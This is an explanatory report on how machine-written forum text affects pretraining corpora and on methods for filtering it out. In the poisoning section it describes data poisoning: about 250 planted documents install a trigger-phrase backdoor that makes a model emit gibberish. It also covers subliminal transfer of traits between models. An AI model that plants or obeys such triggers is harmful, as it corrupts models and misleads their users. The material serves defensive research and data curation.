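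Numbers are also a poor substitute for forum posts. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text instead, which is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot to polish a post. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, other work has found that traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers.

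The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a cheap method of further training. LoRA leaves a model's original matrix of parameters W₀ unchanged and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, full training adjusts 16 million values, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000. In Nief and colleagues' tests, the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as pretraining does.

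The transfer also depended on the surrounding text. One student model named wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same introductory instruction as in training, but in only 13% when given no instruction. Before training, it named them in 9%. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method worked in only one of four models and failed to transfer the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans.

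Conditions in flooded forums are much less favourable for passing traits between models than those in these experiments. The machine-written posts come from many models, which follow different instructions and have no unusual trait in common, and people edit some of the posts. A new model also starts pretraining from random weights rather than its predecessor's. The risk seems greater when a developer deliberately trains a model on text from a closely related one.

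### A few hundred planted documents

The experiments described so far change a noticeable share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that models can learn some behaviours from far less. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

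This is a serious finding for security, because a person could post 250 documents in an afternoon. It is much weaker evidence about a model's values. The trigger appears only in those 250 documents, and gibberish follows it every time, so the corpus contains no counterexamples.

A value such as sympathy for people in trouble appears in very many documents. Suppose a corpus contains a million replies to people asking for help, and 30% are scornful. Adding 250 scornful replies raises the share to 30.02%. Raising it to 40% would take about 167,000. Souly and colleagues' models behaved normally without the trigger, so the planted documents did not change their general behaviour. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted response.

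Subjects that few people have written about fall between these cases. If 50 human posts discuss a newly discovered slug, 250 machine-written posts about it would make up five-sixths of the text. Propaganda networks have had the most success influencing chatbots' live searches on similarly obscure subjects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a few hundred ordinary-looking posts could establish a false belief in pretraining, but that seems more likely than a change in a model's general attitude to other people.

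### The most likely effect of flooding

Of the four routes, flooding would most plausibly affect what models learn from human hostility and people's responses to it. For example, someone on a gardening forum might invite members to invest in a miracle fertiliser. Several members reply that it is a scam, and one explains how a similar offer cost her aunt her savings. A model trained on this thread can learn what a scam looks like and why people object to it. If most of the replies instead come from programs that thank the poster for sharing an exciting opportunity, the corpus still contains the scam but lacks most of the text that would teach a model what is wrong with it.

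Each part of this argument has some evidence behind it. La Cava and colleagues found less conflict in machine-written comments in Reddit's discussion communities, Li and colleagues found that abusive text made abuse easier to suppress, and Maini and colleagues found that explanations of harm made models safer. But these results come from different settings, and the last two come from small models and text that researchers chose. The effect could also be too small to notice, because older archives contain millions of human arguments about scams and insults, and developers can write explanations of harm themselves. The effect would probably matter most for new kinds of fraud or abuse, which the archives don't cover and developers may not yet know about.

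## Telling human text from machine text before training

A developer can reduce the machine-written share of a new crawl by going back to older archives, filtering out documents that look machine-written, giving trusted sources more weight, or asking for evidence of who wrote what. All of these methods keep plenty of human wording, but they are much less reliable at keeping new ideas, partly because many people now use chatbots to write up their own ideas.

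### Archives from before ChatGPT

A developer who trains only on crawls from before ChatGPT avoids nearly all machine-written text but also misses ideas that came later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) takes this approach to an extreme by pretraining a model on historical text.

A developer who discards every crawl after 2022 also loses older human text, because a page can be older than the crawl that collected it. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a 2023 crawl contains many copies of Wikipedia articles in versions going back to 2016. Dates on the pages could help recover such text, but publishers can put any date on a page.

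Detectors also depend on the archives. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) collected more than 370,000 human texts to train a detector and excluded any from after ChatGPT's release to keep out machine text. The detector therefore learned how people wrote before chatbots. If people pick up chatbot vocabulary, such a detector may increasingly mistake their writing for machine text, and tests on old text will not reveal the problem.

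### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus contains one million documents, of which 240,000 are machine-written. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% removes 192,000 of these and leaves 48,000. It also discards 2% of the 760,000 human documents, or 15,200. About 6% of the remaining 792,800 documents are machine-written.

Cutting the machine-written share from 24% to 6% seems worth losing one human document in 50. The table repeats the calculation with error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram, assuming it catches machine text equally well on bilingual pages.

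| Error rates | Machine documents left | Human documents discarded | Machine share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 48,000 | 15,200 | 6.1% |
| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 67,200 | 34,200 | 8.5% |
| Open Pangram, bilingual pages | 67,200 | 216,600 | 11.0% |

The researchers had set the detector's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of the human text in a benchmark, but it wrongly flagged a much larger share of real web pages. These errors clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detector was reacting to page templates. A filter could therefore remove most of one forum and very little of another.

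Text from newer language models is harder to detect. A website classifier that He and Govindan built on Binoculars, an open detector, caught nearly all the sites they made with the website builder Wix in 2025. After Wix overhauled its software in September 2026, the classifier missed all 67 new sites they made. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3.

In a smaller test, Pangram's commercial detector correctly labelled all 1,320 pages, half of them from the new Wix sites. But at the price He and Govindan paid, scoring the 7.75 billion web documents behind K2-Horizon would cost more than $500 million, compared with about $1.5 million for Binoculars. A large developer would presumably negotiate a discount or train its own detector.

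Judging several pages from a site together is a cheaper way to reduce errors. With one page per site, He and Govindan's classifier missed about 15% of the machine-written sites in their main test. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 0.7% to 0.12%. This works because the same person or program usually writes a whole site. On a forum, a developer would have to group posts by member, which doesn't help with members who have posted only once.

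### Whose writing the filter discards

The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English writers comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, which *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) describes and partly repeats. On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the detectors tended to flag predictable text, and that a limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the students' word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays.

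The two groups also differed in age and writing topic. Later evidence is more mixed. The detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Most forum posts are shorter than that, so the gap may still apply to them.

Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in detectors against people writing in Czech as a second language. Czech has complicated word endings, and learners' grammatical mistakes made their essays less predictable than those of native speakers. But the researchers' simplest detector, trained mostly on news and magazines, wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 as machine-written.

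The choice of detector matters at least as much as the writer's background. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none of them as machine-written and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, while four simple detectors based on word probabilities flagged nearly all. Professional editing of the manuscripts raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-alarm rate to 32% but lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show how much false-alarm rates differ between the two groups.

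Formulaic or familiar writing risks being flagged as machine-written, whoever the author is. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that detectors are especially prone to flag the literature-review sections of papers. He and Govindan's classifier flagged a website that hosts the Bible, which language models have probably memorised. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) notes that human text can look more machine-like when it is scored with a model that was pretrained on it. Detectors of this kind should flag unusual writing less often, since they mostly flag text that a model can easily predict.

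Even a strongly biased filter may change a corpus only a little. Suppose second-language writers produced 5% of the human documents in the example, and the filter wrongly discards 10% of theirs but only 1.6% of everyone else's. Their documents would make up a quarter of the 15,200 discarded, yet their share of the human text would fall only from 5% to 4.6%. At the rates Liang and colleagues found, their share would fall to about 2%.

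### Resampling instead of deleting

A developer can also use a detector's score to decide how often a document appears in training, so that a false alarm doesn't remove it outright. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. In each round, they trained the original model further on a mixture of Wikipedia text and text generated in earlier rounds. They then drew documents from the mixture with probabilities

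wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ᵇ / Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ)ᵇ,

where qᵢ is the detector's estimate of the probability that document i is machine-written. A larger b favours human-looking documents more strongly. If b is 2, a document with a q of 10% is 81 times as likely to be drawn as one with a q of 90%. The researchers allowed up to ten copies of the same document.

The detector was 95% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86% accurate on text from new subjects and a new model. Over nine rounds, the models got worse without resampling but stayed roughly stable with it. Resampling lowered final perplexity by 1.5% to 7.4% in 11 of the 12 settings and by 26% in the other. An imperfect detector can therefore prevent collapse in a small experiment.

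When the mixture was half human text, resampling even beat a perfect filter that kept only the human text. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen machine text is useful. But they drew one and a half times as many documents as the mixture contained, so the resampled models apparently trained on three times as many examples as the models given only human text. The extra training may explain some of the advantage.

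The human text came from the same set of Wikipedia articles in every round, so the experiment does not show whether resampling preserves new ideas. Resampling should help a new idea if the post containing it has distinctive human wording, because that post could enter training up to ten times. It would make the idea rarer in the training data if the author had polished the post with a chatbot.

### Scoring a whole corpus

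Single posts are often too short to classify, but thousands of them together may show that something has changed. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole collection on three statistics. These are the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. The score is

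s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where f contains the collection's three statistics, μ contains their averages in human text from before language models, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. With only one statistic, s would be the number of standard deviations from the average. If vocabulary variety averages 0.60 in clean text with a standard deviation of 0.02, a collection at 0.54 scores 3.

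The tests were tiny. The main one used 36 collections of 20 documents each, which mixed hand-written sentences with repetitive templates. The score ranked the collections well by the amount of repetitive text (correlation 0.93), but vocabulary variety alone did better (0.97). The researchers did not compare the method with the obvious alternative of averaging an ordinary detector's scores.

They also tested whether pruning the most suspicious parts of a collection helps a model learn. Their collection contained eight invented facts, and 70% of it was repetitive or machine-written text. Without pruning, the model learned nearly all the facts, so there was little to improve. Pruning 75% of the collection deleted two of the facts in one version of the test and three in the other. It could also delete a new idea that appears in only one or two posts.

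The formula can also penalize new ideas, because s rises when a collection differs from the reference text in either direction. A forum whose members invent many new words could score as high as one full of repetitive spam. Comparing a forum with its own earlier posts would be more informative than comparing it with general web text, but it would still not show whether a sudden change came from inventive members or automated posts. A high score is a reason to review the forum before deleting it.

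### Quality filters that may favour machine style

In 2020, web pages that looked machine-written tended to be low quality. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) ran detectors of machine text on half a billion web pages and found that the detectors picked out machine translations, essay farms and search-engine spam.

Some newer quality filters use machine-written text as examples of good writing. DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble conversations with GPT-4. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the same filter and a second one whose examples of good text are also partly synthetic.

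There is some evidence that this affects which pages filters keep. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, reports how different filters ranked test questions hidden in a large web corpus. It concludes that DCLM-fasttext pushes such questions up the ranking, probably because it favours a short question followed by a direct answer. Chatbots often use this format, but so do textbooks. A direct test would compare the filter's scores for human and machine-written posts on the same subject.

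A quality filter that favors machine style could reverse much of the reduction in machine-written share that a detector achieves. Suppose the corpus from the first example, with 48,000 machine-written and 744,800 human documents, goes through a filter that keeps 30% of the machine-written documents and 12% of the human ones. The machine-written share would rise from 6% to about 14%.

Quality filters are also more likely to discard unusual human writing. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that a reference collection is unlikely to contain examples of every kind of good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering seems to matter little with enough computing power, so developers might eventually need such filters less. But that result comes from web text collected before 2023, which probably contained little machine-written text.

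### Trusted sources

Government and university websites have much less machine-written text than commercial ones, so a developer could give them more weight. Suppose trusted sites supply 10% of a corpus and 6% of their text is machine-written, compared with 26% elsewhere. Overall, 24% of the corpus is then machine-written. Counting each trusted page five times lowers that only to about 19%. It also reduces the weight of all other sites, including most of the forums where a new idea might start, from 90% of the corpus to 64%.

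A site with a good reputation can also start publishing machine-written text. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written, compared with about 1% when they shuffled the dates. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and subject while its posts became shorter and more formulaic. The address CGS.org once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Developers therefore need to check trusted sites again for each new crawl.

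A developer licensing a platform's text could also ask for data about the accounts and posts, which could be better evidence of human writing than the site's reputation. Platforms have records of how old an account is and how fast it posts, and they may be able to record whether a member typed or pasted a post. However, many people would reasonably object to a forum monitoring how they type.

### Posts with two authors

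Detectors disagree most about text that a person and a chatbot wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, on 258 essays and scientific texts to which a language model had contributed a known share of the tokens, typically 77%. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. He and Govindan had language models polish the pages of 328 human-written websites, and their Binoculars-based classifier flagged at most three of the sites in any trial. Whether a polished post reaches a corpus may therefore depend on which detector the developer chooses.

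Marking the machine-written passages within a document would be more precise than labelling the whole document. *LLMTrace* (2025) provides English and Russian data for training detectors to do this, with the position of each machine-written passage. But *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* reports that detectors do poorly when passages are short, when the text often switches between human and machine writing, or when a person has edited the machine-written sentences. All three are common when someone writes a post with a chatbot's help.

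Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, work out when detecting edited machine text becomes impossible. In their model, an editor replaces a share ε of a machine's words in whatever way is hardest to detect. Let R be the largest factor by which the machine favours any word compared with the human writer it most resembles. No detector can work reliably if

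ε ≥ 1 − 1/R.

If R is 1.25, replacing 20% of the words is enough. Today's models overuse some phrases so heavily that R is probably much larger, but R will shrink if the models learn to write more like people.

The three researchers also found a way to improve existing detectors. Many detectors average a score over all the words, so a few surprising words can outweigh the rest. If nine words each score 1 for machine authorship and one scores −12, the average is −0.3, which suggests a human author. Raising every score below −2 to −2 changes the average to 0.7. This change raised the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught by 27 percentage points, at the same target rate of false alarms, when human writing replaced 20% of each text at random positions. However, the surprising words in a polished post may be the part the person contributed, so a detector that gives them less weight is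 more likely to discard a new idea along with the machine's prose.

A record made during writing, such as saved drafts, would be better evidence of who wrote a text than a detector score. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report that nobody has conclusively settled the matter.

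But even a perfect record of who wrote each word doesn't show whose idea it was. If a gardener gives a chatbot a 20-word note about a new slug and posts the 200-word article it returns, the text is almost entirely machine-written but reports a person's discovery. Another gardener might ask a chatbot for slug advice and retype the answer in their own words, which produces human-written text with the chatbot's ideas.

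### The gardener and the spammer

In the table, the gardener who made the new discovery posted that machine-written article on a small forum. On the same forum, a spammer pasted an advertisement for slug pellets that a person wrote in 2015.

| Measure | The gardener's discovery | The spammer's advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Archive from before 2022 | Missing | Kept |
| Detector that flags mixed text | Probably discarded | Probably kept |
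| Resampling by detector score | Rarer in training | More common in training |
| More weight for trusted sites | Less weight | Less weight |
| Proof that a person runs the account | Kept | Kept |
| Limit on the share of machine-written words | Discarded | Kept |

Deduplication would remove most copies of the advertisement, and a quality filter might remove the last one. No similar step would save the gardener's post. Most of these measures select for human wording. Proof that an account belongs to a person shows only that a person posted the text.

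A developer could add a second check for documents that a detector has flagged, comparing their claims with the older archive and keeping documents whose claims seem to be missing from it. Language models are unreliable judges of whether an idea is new, but mistakes here would do fairly little harm, since wrongly keeping a dull article adds only one machine-written document to the corpus. The filter in the first example discards 207,200 documents. If the second check picked out 5% of them for a person to read at one a minute, the work would take about 170 hours. The readers would need to know something about slugs, because a chatbot can also make up a gardening discovery.
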